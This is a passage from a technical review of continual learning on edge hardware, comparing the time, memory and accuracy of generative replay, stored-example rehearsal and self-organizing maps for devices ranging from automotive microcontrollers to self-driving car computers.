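Image quality also improved. After five tasks on CIFAR-10, the Fréchet Inception Distance was 31.4, compared with 43.3 for ordinary replay with a flow model and 25.9 for joint training. Palma and colleagues explain that small errors in the steps only change where the new model learns the old velocity, whereas in ordinary replay they end up in the training images. These scores come from trying several values of $\lambda$ for every task, each in a separate training run. Weighting all tasks equally avoids those runs and gave a score of 38.6, compared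 with 92.4 for ordinary replay with the same weighting.

Another version learns the average velocity over longer time intervals, so it can reach $x_t$ in one to four steps. It scored 33.3 with a single step. However, learning the average velocity takes extra memory, and this version saved time only where ordinary sampling would have needed many steps.

Trajectory replay protects the generator from forgetting without producing finished old images. An encoder that relies on the generator for replay still needs those images, and producing them requires the full sampling process. The generator could train on the same images, so trajectory replay would save no sampling in such a system, although it might still keep the generator more accurate.

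### Measured costs on large graphics processors

*DR.WILSS* (Marx, Barbato and colleagues, 2026) timed generative replay on a Titan RTX, a workstation graphics card. The network in the study assigns every pixel of a photograph to an object class. It first learned 15 classes, then five more from human labels that stated only which objects each photograph contained. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated pictures of the first 15 classes for replay.

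| Part of the process | Time |
|---|---|
| Training the segmentation network without replay | 40 minutes |
| Training it with replay | 80 minutes |
| Adapting Stable Diffusion to the photographs | 30 minutes |
| Producing 9,568 images at 6.7 seconds each | 18 hours |

Replay doubled the network's training time because half of every batch consisted of old examples. Replaying stored images would have doubled it too. The extra time for using a generator came from the other two steps, which brought the total to almost 20 hours, about 30 times as long as training without replay. Marx and colleagues did not try to make generation fast, and they expect that common optimizations would speed it up without affecting the results. Even at ten times the speed, generation would take longer than training the segmentation network.

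Stable Diffusion 2.1 has more than a billion weights, which take about 5 GB at 32 bits each. The 9,568 generated images take 7.5 GB as raw pixels, but they would be several times smaller as JPEG files, and so probably smaller than the generator. Replaying real photographs also gave better results, scoring 73.0 against 71.4 for generated ones on a 100-point scale of how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. When the last five classes arrived one at a time, real photographs scored 70.1 and generated ones 60.4. For this system, a buffer of real photographs would probably have used less memory and time and given better accuracy.

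Stable Diffusion XL, a larger generator, took 15 seconds per image, and the network trained on its images was less accurate than one trained on the smaller generator's images, especially when classes arrived one at a time.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes*. They train a detector to recognise fake faces as new methods of faking appear. On an A100, a data-centre processor, training the detector takes 1.31 hours per task and generating an image takes 0.043 seconds. Producing 10,000 images would therefore add about seven minutes, which supports their description of the sampling overhead as minor.

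Training the generator adds 1.06 hours per task, or 81% of the detector's own training time. Shen and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off because it does not slow the detector down in use, but a device that has to do its own training would still have to spend the extra time.

Sampling was over 150 times faster per image than in the experiments of Marx and colleagues. A faster processor and smaller images probably explain part of the difference, and the number of denoising steps may explain more. Estimates of the computation diffusion replay needs therefore depend heavily on the set-up.

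Shen and colleagues also report that their generator takes 38.2 MB, compared with 0.3 MB for each stored image. By these figures, the generator saves storage once it replaces at least 128 images. But the 38.2 MB appears to cover only the small sets of weights added to adapt a fixed diffusion model, not the model itself. If that model had 300 million weights, it would take 1.2 GB, as much as 4,000 stored images. The figure for stored images also seems high, since a raw colour image at the detector's resolution of 256 by 256 pixels takes 0.2 MB.

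*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) measured the computing resources needed to enlarge ordinary training sets with diffusion models, also on graphics processors. Generating the images used the most resources, as it did for Marx and colleagues.

The measurements above all come from training with labels. Mandalika and colleagues, whose method starts from unlabelled images, report about eight hours of training on an A100 system. They got their best results with 1,000 generated images per class, and using 10,000 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 98.1% to 97.5%, but Shen and colleagues found that more replayed images consistently helped. The number of images a system needs affects its running time as much as the time per image does.

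### Avoiding a separately trained generator

A frozen pretrained generator needs no gradients, optimizer state or second copy. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) uses one in supervised experiments and describes a problem with it. Old classes appear in training only as generated images and new classes only as real ones, so the classifier can separate old from new by detecting whether an image is generated. It then tends to assign real photographs of old classes to new classes.

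The paper's solution, DREAM, generates images of the new classes as well as the old ones, measures how the features of the new-class images differ from those of the real images, and suppresses that difference. DREAM reduces generator training, but it has to generate more images and run a vision-language model that describes the real images in words, so that the generator can recreate similar ones later. Self-supervised encoders don't use class labels, but those that learn to tell images apart, such as SimCLR, could use the same shortcut.

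*Generative Replay for Equilibrium Propagation* (Cook, Sassatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses one network as both classifier and generator. It is a Hopfield network, whose units influence one another until they settle into a stable state. With the input held fixed, the network settles on a class. If the input can change too, the network settles on an input and a class together, and this pair serves as a replayed example. The design is meant for analog chips, which could run this settling process with little power.

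This removes the separate generator but not the frozen copy, so the device still has to store the weights twice. Learning to produce inputs also made the network a worse classifier. When it trained on all the digits at once, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.2%. The results for five supervised tasks, in per cent, were:

| Replay | Digits | CIFAR-10 features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 21.9 |
| Separate generator | 74.8 | 50.5 |
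| The network's own output | 75.3 | 56.1 |
| Stored examples | 85.6 | 76.6 |

Replaying the generated images prevented much of the forgetting, even though they rarely looked like digits. Cook and colleagues argue that the method suits low-power hardware because it needs no extra components, but they do not support this with measurements from a chip.

### Privacy

Generative replay also spares the device from having to keep private images, an advantage that measurements of memory and computation don't capture. A car's buffer might contain faces and number plates. Marx and colleagues store only captions such as "photo of a motorbike, a person and a car".

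A generator could still memorise and reproduce its training images. Shen and colleagues tested for this by using two face-recognition networks to compare generated faces with the training faces, and found similarities close to zero. This is good evidence that the generator usually produces new faces, although a few copies among many new faces would hardly change the overall result.

### Missing measurements on edge devices

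No one appears to have published measurements of the time, memory or energy that generative replay uses on an edge device. Rios and Itti call their method ideal for mobile devices, but they support this only with accuracy scores and a count of weights.

Measurements do exist for methods without a generator. *LifeLearner* (2023) reports running times and energy use on two small computers, the Jetson Nano and the Raspberry Pi 3B+. Ravaglia and colleagues report an operating time of 317 hours on a typical embedded-device battery for their chip, which replays stored features.

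Large diffusion models are a poor fit for small hardware. A device a hundred times slower than the Titan RTX would need 11 minutes to generate each image in Marx and colleagues' experiment, and 74 days to generate all 9,568. Small one-pass generators are more realistic because, by the count above, they need only about twice as much computation as rehearsal. However, their images may not be good enough. When Rios and Itti tested replay from a GAN without any stored images, accuracy was 94.9% on handwritten digits but only 46.8% on photographs of house numbers.

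## Which resource runs out first, from microcontrollers to car computers

The last premise of the argument against replay is that edge devices, including those in self-driving cars, have too little memory for an adequate sample of old data. Shaheen and colleagues likewise wrote in 2021 that rehearsal requires a large storage capacity. Whether this is true depends on the device, because the largest computers in cars have thousands of times as much memory as the smallest. It also depends on the training method, because a method that goes over each image hundreds of times can run out of computing time long before it fills the storage.

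### Three classes of hardware

The table compares an automotive microcontroller, a small graphics processor for robots and the main computer of a self-driving car. Working memory holds the data the processor is using, and storage keeps data when the power is off.

| | Infineon AURIX TC4Dx | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 8 GB | NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Microcontroller | Embedded graphics processor | Driving computer |
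| Working memory | 10 MB | 8 GB | 64 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | – | 102 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Storage | Up to 20 MB | External card or drive | 256 GB |
| Peak speed | Six cores at 500 MHz | 67 trillion operations/s | 1,000 trillion operations/s |
| Power | – | 7–25 W | 350 W |

The figures come from Infineon's *AURIX™ TC4Dx microcontroller family*, NVIDIA's page on the Jetson Orin range, and NVIDIA's (2025) specification for the Thor driving kit. Infineon gives no power figure, but the microcontroller-class research chips of Ravaglia and Guedes ran on tens of milliwatts. The Thor kit is a development platform, so a production car may have less memory.

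The phrase "car controller" can refer to devices at either end of this table. In the car industry it usually means a microcontroller, such as the one that runs the brakes or, in Infineon's example, controls the vehicle's motion. In writing about self-driving cars it often means the computer that processes the camera images. The Thor kit contains both, since its board also has a safety microcontroller, the Renesas U2A16. Renesas lists a chip from that family with 16 MB of program storage, 3.5 MB of working memory and a clock speed of 400 MHz. The fourth premise is obviously true if a rehearsal buffer has to fit into that chip. But a network that learns from camera images would normally run on the main processor, which has about 18,000 times as much working memory.

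Car computers have also gained computing speed faster than they have gained memory. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* shows that from the Orin kit to the newer Thor kit, peak speed rose almost fourfold and working memory doubled, but memory bandwidth rose by only about a third and storage stayed at 256 GB.

Manufacturers also have reasons to install less working memory. When NVIDIA announced two smaller robot modules in July 2026, it said that moving to one of them would help customers cut costs "amid high memory prices". Two makers of humanoid robots had already trimmed their software by up to 15 GB so they could replace a 64 GB module with a 32 GB one. A robot built this way has little memory left for learning.

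### What eight cameras produce

A raw colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes 6.2 MB. Eight cameras at 30 frames a second therefore produce

$$8 \times 30 \times 6.2\ \text{MB} \approx 1.5\ \text{GB per second}$$

A terabyte holds about 11 minutes of this, and the driving kit's 256 GB holds less than three.

Rehearsal needs only a sample of the data, so it takes much less storage than the figures above, which assume the car keeps everything. Seven thousand raw frames take about 44 GB, or 17% of the kit's storage. Many image networks shrink their inputs first, and at 224 by 224 pixels the same frames take 1.1 GB.

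The data rate matters more for choosing the sample. A car that drives for an hour a day records about 315 million frames in a year, so a buffer of 7,000 keeps one in 45,000, or one frame from one camera for every three minutes of driving. The car can hold the full stream only briefly, so it has to select frames soon after recording them.

Video compression makes the kit's storage last longer. The Thor kit's encoder can compress up to 3.1 billion pixels a second, and eight cameras produce only 0.5 billion. If each compressed stream took 5 megabits a second, a plausible rate for video of this size, an hour of driving would take 18 GB and the kit could hold 14 hours. The car could then select its sample in the evening from the whole day's footage. Compressed video is awkward to use as a rehearsal buffer, though, because most frames are stored as changes from neighbouring frames, so the decoder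 may have to process many frames to recover one.

### Is storage or computation scarce?

Two papers from 2023 argue that continual learning research has focused on the wrong resource, storage rather than computation. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (Prabhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) calculates that storing CLOC, a collection of 39 million photographs, in phone flash memory would have cost about $4 million in 2000 and $70 in 2022. Training a standard rehearsal method on the same photographs costs over $2,000 in a commercial data centre, and the paper lists training on a phone as "Not Currently Feasible".

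Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) make a similar comparison for CLEAR, a smaller collection, in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*. Storing it in the cloud costs at most six cents a month, while one training run costs about $100, enough to pay for nearly 140 years of storage.

The second paper also tested continual learning with limited computation and unlimited storage. In its main experiments, a supervised network started with 1.2 million stored images and received 60,000 more at each of 20 steps. It could train on 600,000 images per step, about half of the stored images at the start and a quarter by the end. The simplest method drew its training images at random from everything stored. More elaborate methods, including several ways of selecting examples and several kinds of distillation, did no better within the same budget. The gap between these methods and random sampling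 widened as the budget shrank.

A larger buffer therefore helps less when replay time is limited. If a device has time to replay only 10,000 examples, storing a million gives it more variety to draw from, but it will never use most of them.

The price comparisons are less relevant to a car because they use cloud rents, and a cloud customer can always rent more storage or computing power. A car's storage and processor are fixed when it leaves the factory, and using them only consumes electricity and causes wear. Judging by the prices in the first paper, CLOC takes up two to four terabytes, which would be cheap to store in a data centre but is roughly ten times the driving kit's storage capacity. Prabhu and colleagues concede that limited storage is a realistic assumption for "offline embodied artificial agents", which would include a robot or car without a connection.

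Their own method needs much less space. It keeps a pretrained network frozen and stores 256 features for each image with its label. To classify a new image, it finds the most similar stored features and takes a vote among their labels. At four bytes per feature, all 39 million images would take 40 GB, not counting the index that makes the search fast. The method needs no retraining, and it scored more than 20 points higher than rehearsal methods that kept every image. However, it needs the true label of every image soon after classifying it. It also doesn't address the main problem for an unlabelled learner, because its features never improve.

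Researchers who work with microcontrollers reach the opposite conclusion about memory. In the survey by Pavan and colleagues, the buffer often used more memory than any other part of the system. A microcontroller that has filled its 10 MB cannot get more memory by computing for longer. Even with a heavily compressed buffer, Hypnos needs about 10 MB in the charger that does its training. That equals the entire working memory of the Infineon chip, which also has to hold the data of the program that controls the car.

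### One night of training

A rough calculation shows where each device reaches its limit. Suppose the device trains ResNet-50, the network in both papers from 2023, for eight hours while the car or robot is parked. Processing one image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 8 billion operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. A training step takes about three times that, or 24 billion. A self-supervised method that uses two views of each image needs 48 billion, so 200 passes over the data, as in the experiments of Madaan and colleagues, take 9.6 trillion operations per image.

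The advertised peak speeds overstate how fast these devices can train networks, because they apply to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers and training usually uses 16 or 32 bits. NVIDIA lists the older DRIVE Orin kit at 254 trillion 8-bit operations a second but only 5.2 trillion 32-bit ones, a ratio of 49. The table's estimate for Thor assumes the same ratio. The estimates for the Jetson and the microcontroller assume two operations per cycle from each of the Jetson's 1,024 graphics cores and each of the microcontroller's six main cores.

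| Device | 32-bit operations/s | Images in eight hours, 200 passes | Space for those images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURIX TC4Dx | 6 billion | 18 | 2.7 MB |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 2.1 trillion | 6,300 | 0.9 GB |
| DRIVE AGX Thor | About 20 trillion | 61,000 | 9 GB |

The counts include new and replayed images. On the Jetson and the driving computer, time runs out while storage is still nearly empty. A larger buffer would not help unless the network made fewer passes over each image.

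These are best cases for 32-bit training, since real programs rarely reach a processor's peak speed. Training with 16-bit numbers could be several times faster, but that probably wouldn't change which resource runs out first.

The number of passes could change which resource runs out first. A method that uses each image once could process 200 times as many images in the same time. The driving computer would then get through about 12 million images in a night, and storing them as raw pixels would take 1.8 TB, seven times its storage. So computation is the tighter limit when training takes many passes, but storage can become tighter when it takes only one. Existing single-pass methods are much less accurate, however.

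The microcontroller runs out of memory before speed matters. It cannot train ResNet-50, whose roughly 25 million weights take 100 MB at 32 bits each. A network with one million weights would need 4 MB for the weights and another 4 MB for their gradients, leaving 2 MB for the layer outputs, the buffer and everything else the chip does. The Adam optimizer's two running averages would need 8 MB more, which would not fit.

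Working memory can also run out on the driving computer if the network trains on full camera frames. A frame has about 127 times as many pixels as a 128-by-128 image. The early layers of MobileNetV1 produce 5.3 MB of values for the smaller image, so they would produce about 670 MB for a full frame. At that size, the values for only about 95 frames would fit into 64 GB, even with nothing else in memory. SCALE, which compares 512 views in each step, would need 340 GB. A buffer of 7,000 raw frames would be easier to fit, because it could stay in storage while the program loaded a few frames at a time.

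While a car is moving, its computer has to interpret camera images in real time, and learning can use only the processing capacity that is left. Training while the car is parked avoids this conflict. Running the kit at its full 350 W for an hour uses 0.35 kWh, about enough to drive an electric car two kilometres. That is little for a car plugged in overnight, but the Jetson's 25 W would be a considerable load for a small battery-powered robot.

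### A chip that computes in its memory

*Leveraging ECRAM for Edge Continual Learning* (Tasnim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accelerator called CLASP that does the multiplications inside the memory to reduce the time and energy spent moving data. It stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device in a grid. A voltage on each row represents an input, and the current through each device is the voltage times the conductance. Currents in the same column add up, so the grid multiplies and sums in one step without moving the weights.

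Analog circuits like this are noisy, and errors can accumulate when a network trains on them. CLASP uses electrochemical memory devices that can each hold 256 distinguishable values. In simulation, a small network trained with labels and replay reached 84.2% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 90.9% on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. Versions of CLASP with other types of memory reached only 28% to 60%.

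The simulated chip ran replay 34 times as fast as the graphics card and used 1/112 as much energy, but the small test network favored the chip. The network had about 100,000 weights, and Tasnim and colleagues explain that at this size, the overhead of starting each operation takes up most of a graphics card's running time. A larger network would use the card more efficiently.

Once the grid had sped up the multiplications in the simulation, the slowest parts were calculating gradients on the ordinary processor and storing intermediate results, which suggests that these would be the next limits. They are also why all versions of CLASP ran at similar speeds. Tasnim and colleagues describe how the chip could run self-supervised training, but they did not test this.

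### Replay in driving models

Two studies have tested replay for trajectory prediction, in which a network predicts where nearby vehicles will be a few seconds later. Nobody has to label the data, because the car can record where the vehicles went. But it needs a system to detect and track them, and that system has usually been trained with labels.

In *Lifelong Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Framework Based on Generative Replay*, Bao, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a prediction network on five sets of traffic recordings in sequence. The first four sets came from two American highways, a German highway and a merging lane in China, and the fifth came from the first highway at a later time of day. A GAN learned to generate traffic scenes, and the prediction network trained on its output.

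They tried two ways of updating the GAN. In one, the new GAN trained on a mix of real new scenes and scenes generated by the previous GAN. In the other, a temporary GAN first learned the new road, and the final GAN then trained on scenes generated by the previous and temporary GANs. The table gives the error in metres for predictions five seconds ahead, after training on all five sets.

| Road | All data at once | First road only | No protection | Replay with real new scenes | Replay with two GANs |
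|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 101, earlier | 7.30 | 7.06 | 6.53 | 7.32 | 7.25 |
| Interstate 80 | 6.80 | 9.57 | 7.34 | 7.67 | 6.85 |
| German highway | 7.01 | 12.25 | 13.81 | 7.07 | 6.66 |
| Chinese merging lane | 4.09 | 4.86 | 5.33 | 4.89 | 4.82 |
| US 101, later | 5.92 | 5.67 | 5.20 | 5.90 | 5.96 |
| Mean | 6.22 | 7.88 | 7.64 | 6.57 | 6.31 |

Replay brought the mean error close to that of joint training, but most of the improvement came from the German highway, where replay halved the error. On the Chinese merging lane, replay did no better than a network trained only on the first American highway, so it preserved little that was specific to the lane. Replay also increased the error on the most recent road by about 0.7 metres.

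A car could keep its trajectory recordings instead of using generative replay, which Bao and colleagues chose because they assumed that a car could not store much of this data. A scene with five vehicles at 41 moments needs 410 coordinates, or 1.6 kB at four bytes each. The roughly 530,000 scenes that the paper counts would take about 0.9 GB, less than 1% of the driving kit's storage.

*H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) does store real examples. Its task-free method fills half the buffer with a reservoir sample and half with examples chosen to differ from one another. It measures difference by comparing gradients, so two scenes count as similar if they would change the weights in similar ways. During replay, the network learns both the true outcome of a stored scene and its own original prediction.

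The longest test used eight intersections, roundabouts and merging lanes in three countries, in sequence. The network made six guesses about where a vehicle would be three seconds later, and the error is the distance from the best guess to the true position. The final average error was 2.35 metres without replay, 0.91 metres with 2,000 stored examples and 0.84 metres with joint training. Increasing the buffer from 500 to 4,000 examples reduced the average loss on earlier roads from 0.27 to 0.08 metres.

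The paper describes a buffer of 2,000 examples as 0.8% of the data, but in one place it gives the buffer size in batches. If the buffer holds 2,000 batches of eight examples, the share is about 6%. The paper also reports that H2C reduced forgetting by 5.26 metres "on average", but that figure is the sum over four tests, and the mean is 1.3 metres.

In the three shorter tests, H2C was slightly more accurate than joint training. The experiments show only that H2C needs less stored data, though Lin and colleagues present the higher accuracy as evidence that it needs far less computation. Joint training made a single pass over the examples, while H2C trained on old examples again alongside each new one, so H2C probably had the advantage of more training. Choosing the examples adds further computation, because H2C has to compute gradients for each new scene and several stored ones.

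Bao and colleagues trained their network on a desktop machine with a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, and Lin and colleagues trained theirs on a server with an RTX 4090, so neither trained on a car's computer. Both worked from cleaned-up recordings. In their survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) warn that benchmarks usually assume perfect information about the surrounding vehicles. A real car's tracker sometimes loses a vehicle or confuses it with another, and a network learning on the road would learn from these errors too.

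### Retraining in a data centre

A car can also send selected data to a data centre and receive new weights. Wang and colleagues describe such a cycle, in which the system detects and stores situations unlike its training data, has them annotated and adds them to the data for the next round of training. The data centre can keep all the old examples and mix them with the new ones, so catastrophic forgetting is much less of a problem.

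A fleet spreads the cost of training over many cars. A $100 training run, as in the CLEAR example, costs a tenth of a cent per car in a fleet of 100,000. Training a full driving system would cost far more, but the cost per car would still be a small part of the total.

Limited bandwidth makes it impractical to send everything. Over a connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the 18 GB of compressed video from an hour's driving would take four hours to send. Seven thousand separate frames at half a megabyte each would take 47 minutes. The new weights for a network the size of ResNet-50 would take less than a minute and a half to transfer at the same rate. A car that uses the data centre therefore still has to choose its examples carefully, as it would for a rehearsal buffer.

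Privacy is a stronger reason to train in the car. Street images show faces and number plates, and a series of them reveals where the driver has been. Sending compressed features instead of images would save bandwidth but would not make the data anonymous, because a suitable decoder can turn features back into images, as EEC does. Keeping a buffer in the car avoids the transfer, but anyone with access to the car's storage could still extract the images.

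The cycle also takes time, because the data centre has to collect enough examples, have people annotate some of them, train the network and test it. A delay of days or weeks may be acceptable for a change of season or a move to a new city. Training on the device would be more useful for a robot that has no connection, or that has to adapt to one building within hours. But training elsewhere is an established approach for robots too. NVIDIA says developers can adapt its Cosmos 3 Edge model, which has 4 billion weights, to a particular robot in about a day and then deploy it on a Thor module.

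### Testing a car after its weights change

If a car trains its own network, the new weights have to be shown to be safe. Infineon advertises its microcontroller as meeting the strictest level of ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, and NVIDIA describes its driving software as certifiable under the same standard. Such assessments cover a particular design, so if the network changes overnight, evidence about how the old weights behaved may no longer apply.

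Collecting new evidence on the road would take a great deal of driving. If a system fails at a rate of $r$ times per kilometre, the chance that it drives $n$ kilometres without failing is $e^{-rn}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, a test without failures has to be long enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

For a rate of one failure per million kilometres, the test needs three million kilometres. A thousand cars with identical weights could cover that distance in 50 hours at 60 km/h. A single car with its own weights would need almost six years of continuous driving, and would have to start again after its next update. Simulations and recorded scenes can replace much of this driving, but running them separately for every car would add to the computation already needed for training.

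Wang and colleagues point out that more accurate motion prediction does not necessarily improve the whole system, because a car's planning software has to use the predictions. If developers tuned the planner to compensate for a particular prediction error, removing that error could make the car brake too late or too often. Testing the prediction network alone would not reveal this problem.

With trajectory prediction, the car can check a new network without labels. It could run the old and new networks side by side for several days, let only the old one influence its driving, and compare both sets of predictions with what the other vehicles did. To detect forgetting, it could repeat the comparison on stored scenes from earlier roads. Those scenes would have to stay out of the training data, but 10,000 of them would take only about 16 MB. Running both networks would take extra computing power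 while the car is moving, when it has the least to spare.

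## Learning without stored or generated examples

Replay is the most common protection against forgetting, but some methods work without storing or generating old examples. They keep prototypes that later inputs can barely change, a frozen copy of the network from before the current task, or a record of how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks. All of these use memory, sometimes more than a replay buffer would.

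### The classical self-organizing map

Vaidya and colleagues, whose paper contains the argument against replay, propose a continual version of the self-organizing map as an alternative. The classical map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982, is a grid of units. Each unit holds a prototype with as many values as an input, so 784 for an MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels. For each input, the program does the following:

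1. It computes the distance from the input to every prototype.
2. It picks the unit with the smallest distance, called the best matching unit.
3. It moves that unit's prototype towards the input.
4. It also moves the prototypes of nearby units on the grid, but less far.

If $u$ is the best matching unit, the update for unit $i$ is

$$m_i \leftarrow m_i + \lambda\, e^{-d(u,i)^2/2\sigma^2}\,(x - m_i)$$

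where $\lambda$ is the learning rate, $d(u,i)$ is the distance between the two units on the grid and $\sigma$ is the radius. With a learning rate of 0.07 and a radius of 1.5, the winner moves 7% of the way to the input and its direct neighbours move 5.6%. Because neighbours move together, units that are close on the grid end up with similar prototypes, such as slanted 1s beside upright 1s. All units share one learning rate and one radius, and both shrink during training.

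Such a map can forget even though each input changes only a few units, because those are often units that an earlier class needs. Suppose that images have 20 pixels and that every image of class A has the same single white pixel (1) on a black background (0). One unit has learned class A exactly, and an untrained unit is grey, with 0.5 in every pixel. Class B then arrives, with its white pixel in a different place. Its squared distance to the class A unit is 2, because they differ in two pixels, and its squared distance to the grey unit is 20 × 0.25 = 5. The class A unit is closer, so it wins and moves towards B. With repeated updates it loses A, while the untrained unit stays unused.

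### Three changes for continual learning

The continual map gives each unit a second vector, the running variance, which tracks how much each pixel varies among the inputs that the unit wins:

$$\omega_i^2 \leftarrow 0.9\,\omega_i^2 + 0.1\,(x - m_i)^2$$

The second change is to divide by the square root of this variance when comparing an input with a prototype. The distance, summed over pixels $p$, becomes

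$$D_i(x) = \sum_p \frac{(x_p - m_{i,p})^2}{\omega_{i,p}}$$

Suppose that after many images of class A, $\omega$ has fallen to 0.1 for every pixel of the class A unit. That unit's distance from B is now 2/0.1 = 20. The untrained unit starts with a variance of 0.5, so its $\omega$ is 0.71 and its distance is 5/0.71, or about 7. The untrained unit therefore wins and learns class B. An image of class A that is off by 0.1 in two pixels has a distance of 0.2 from the class A unit, so the class A unit still wins for that image.

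The starting variance therefore controls how easily new kinds of input reach unused units. Vaidya and colleagues advise setting it slightly above the variance of the data. They use 0.5, which is twice the maximum possible variance for values between 0 and 1.

The third change gives each unit its own learning rate and radius, which shrink only when that unit wins. The printed formula lacks the minus sign needed for shrinking, and it is unclear whether the decay compounds. Either way, a unit's learning rate falls to 1% of its starting value within 20 to 210 wins. With 60,000 training images and 225 units, each unit wins about 270 times on average, so most units have almost stopped learning by the end of training. A unit that has never won can still learn at its starting rate. A winner also never moves units outside its radius.

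None of this requires labels or task boundaries. But a nearly frozen unit cannot follow gradual change. If a street's appearance slowly changes from summer to winter, the winter scenes have to occupy new units, and a map of fixed size eventually runs out of unused ones.

### Results on digits, clothes and characters

Vaidya and colleagues presented one class at a time and used each image once. The table gives average accuracy after the last class, in per cent.

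| | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical map | 22.9 | 32.1 | 23.7 |
| Continual map | 85.0 | 75.1 | 81.6 |

About 46 points of the 62-point gain on digits come from learning new digits better, and the other 16 from forgetting them less. Just after learning each digit, the classical map averaged 46.4% accuracy on it, and the continual map averaged 92.3%. This improvement in learning fits the mechanism, since the scaled distance gives new digits their own units.

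Similar digits still interfered with one another. When the 9s arrived, accuracy fell from 93% to 79% on 4s and from 92% to 81% on 7s, but hardly changed on 0s and 1s. Accuracy on the 9s reached only 72%. Vaidya and colleagues acknowledge that the map gives more units to the classes that arrive first.

The comparison with the classical map is not quite even. On clothing and Japanese characters, the classical map had 400 units, while the continual map had 625 and 1,225 respectively. The classical map also used a radius of 0.6 instead of 1.5, so a winner's neighbours moved only a quarter as far as the winner, compared with four-fifths in the continual map. The classical map's learning-rate schedule must also have differed from the published one. If time is counted in images, as the paper states, the rate drops to a thousandth of its starting value within about 100 images, and a map trained that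 way could not have filled up with 8s and 9s, as the reported one did.

A third model, the dendritic map, did worse than both on all three data sets. Vaidya and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code was not public. Its accuracy on the Japanese characters averaged 13% just after it learned each class, which is close to guessing, so it is a weak baseline.

### The result on CIFAR-10

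On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the continual map reached 31.3%, compared with 29.5% for SCALE, the single-pass method with a buffer. The difference is larger than the variation between runs, but SCALE had a buffer of only 256 images. In its developers' own tests, it reached 32.2% with a buffer of 1,280 images on a somewhat different CIFAR-10 stream. These results suggest that the two methods perform similarly and that both perform poorly.

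Eight supervised methods scored between 9.9% and 14.8% in the same comparison, where guessing gives 10%. Most of them were designed to make many passes over each task but made only one here. Their scores show that they do not suit single-pass learning, but the map might not beat them under the conditions they were designed for.

An appendix to the paper also reports average results of about 87% for CIFAR-10 in five tasks. That figure is probably a mistake, because the listed settings are for images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of MNIST digits, and the scores closely follow those in the corresponding MNIST table.

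### What the convergence proofs establish

Vaidya and colleagues also offer proofs that the continual map reaches an equilibrium and so mitigates forgetting. The first proof shows that the running variance stays bounded if the inputs are bounded. But a bounded quantity can keep changing, and the running variance depends almost entirely on recent inputs. After a unit wins 50 more times, everything before those wins has a combined weight of $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%.

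The second proof assumes that the neighbourhood function shrinks over time, and so establishes that the prototypes move by smaller and smaller steps. These steps can still add up to a large change. For example, a running mean also takes ever smaller steps, yet it ends up halfway between old and new data after equal amounts of each. A guarantee against forgetting would have to limit how far a prototype can move in total, or how much accuracy the map can lose. The proof does neither, so the evidence that the continual map forgets less is experimental.

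### How much memory a map takes

Each unit stores two vectors, which take eight bytes per pixel at 32 bits per value. A raw greyscale image takes one byte per pixel, so each unit uses as much space as eight raw images.

| Map | Units | Memory | Raw images in the same space | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 15 by 15 | 225 | 1.4 MB | 1,800 | 3% |
| Digits, 20 by 20 | 400 | 2.5 MB | 3,200 | 5% |
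| Japanese characters, 35 by 35 | 1,225 | 7.7 MB | 9,800 | 16% |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, 100 by 100 | 10,000 | 82 MB | 80,000 | 160% |

The paper's main text gives both sizes for the digit map, but the appendix lists 15 by 15 for the reported score. It lists the 100 by 100 map for the CIFAR-10 score. That map takes 82 MB, while all 50,000 greyscale training images take 51 MB, so a device that can hold the map could store the whole training set instead. The CIFAR-10 result therefore cannot support the claim that small devices lack the memory for an adequate sample.

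The digit map is better suited to small hardware. At 1.4 MB, it would fit into the Infineon microcontroller's 10 MB working memory, and finding the best match for an image takes only about 176,000 pixel comparisons. Rehearsal needs memory for a network as well as for the buffer, so comparing the map with the buffer alone would be unfair. A more direct test, which Vaidya and colleagues did not run, would replace the prototypes with a random sample of 1,800 raw images and label each new image by its nearest stored neighbour.

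Camera images would be much harder. A map of 225 units for 128 by 128 pixel colour images would take 88 MB. It would also compare images pixel by pixel, so a car a little further to the left could match a different unit. A map could work on an encoder's features instead of pixels, but then the encoder would have to avoid forgetting too.

### A map that generates its own replay

*Class Incremental Continual Learning with Self-Organizing Maps and Variational Autoencoders* (Thapa, Ororbia and Desell, 2025) combines a map with an encoder in this way. The method uses replay but stores no images. Each map unit keeps the running mean and spread of the inputs for which it was the closest match. Before a new class arrives, the program draws artificial examples from these statistics and mixes them with the new data. For CIFAR images, a variational autoencoder compresses each picture to 128 values,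 the map takes these codes as input, and the decoder turns sampled codes back into pictures.

With one class per task, the method reached 95.2% on digits, 54.2% on CIFAR-10 and 12.4% on CIFAR-100. Giving every unit its own autoencoder lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 46.1%, probably because each autoencoder had too few images to learn from.

The CIFAR-10 version saves no memory. Each of its 1,600 units stores a table of 128 by 128 values that records how the code values vary together. At 32 bits per value, these tables take 105 MB and the autoencoder's 12.6 million weights take another 50 MB. The total of 155 MB is slightly more than the 154 MB needed for the raw colour training set. The program also trains the autoencoder for 200 passes and the map for 150, so it cannot learn from a single-pass stream.

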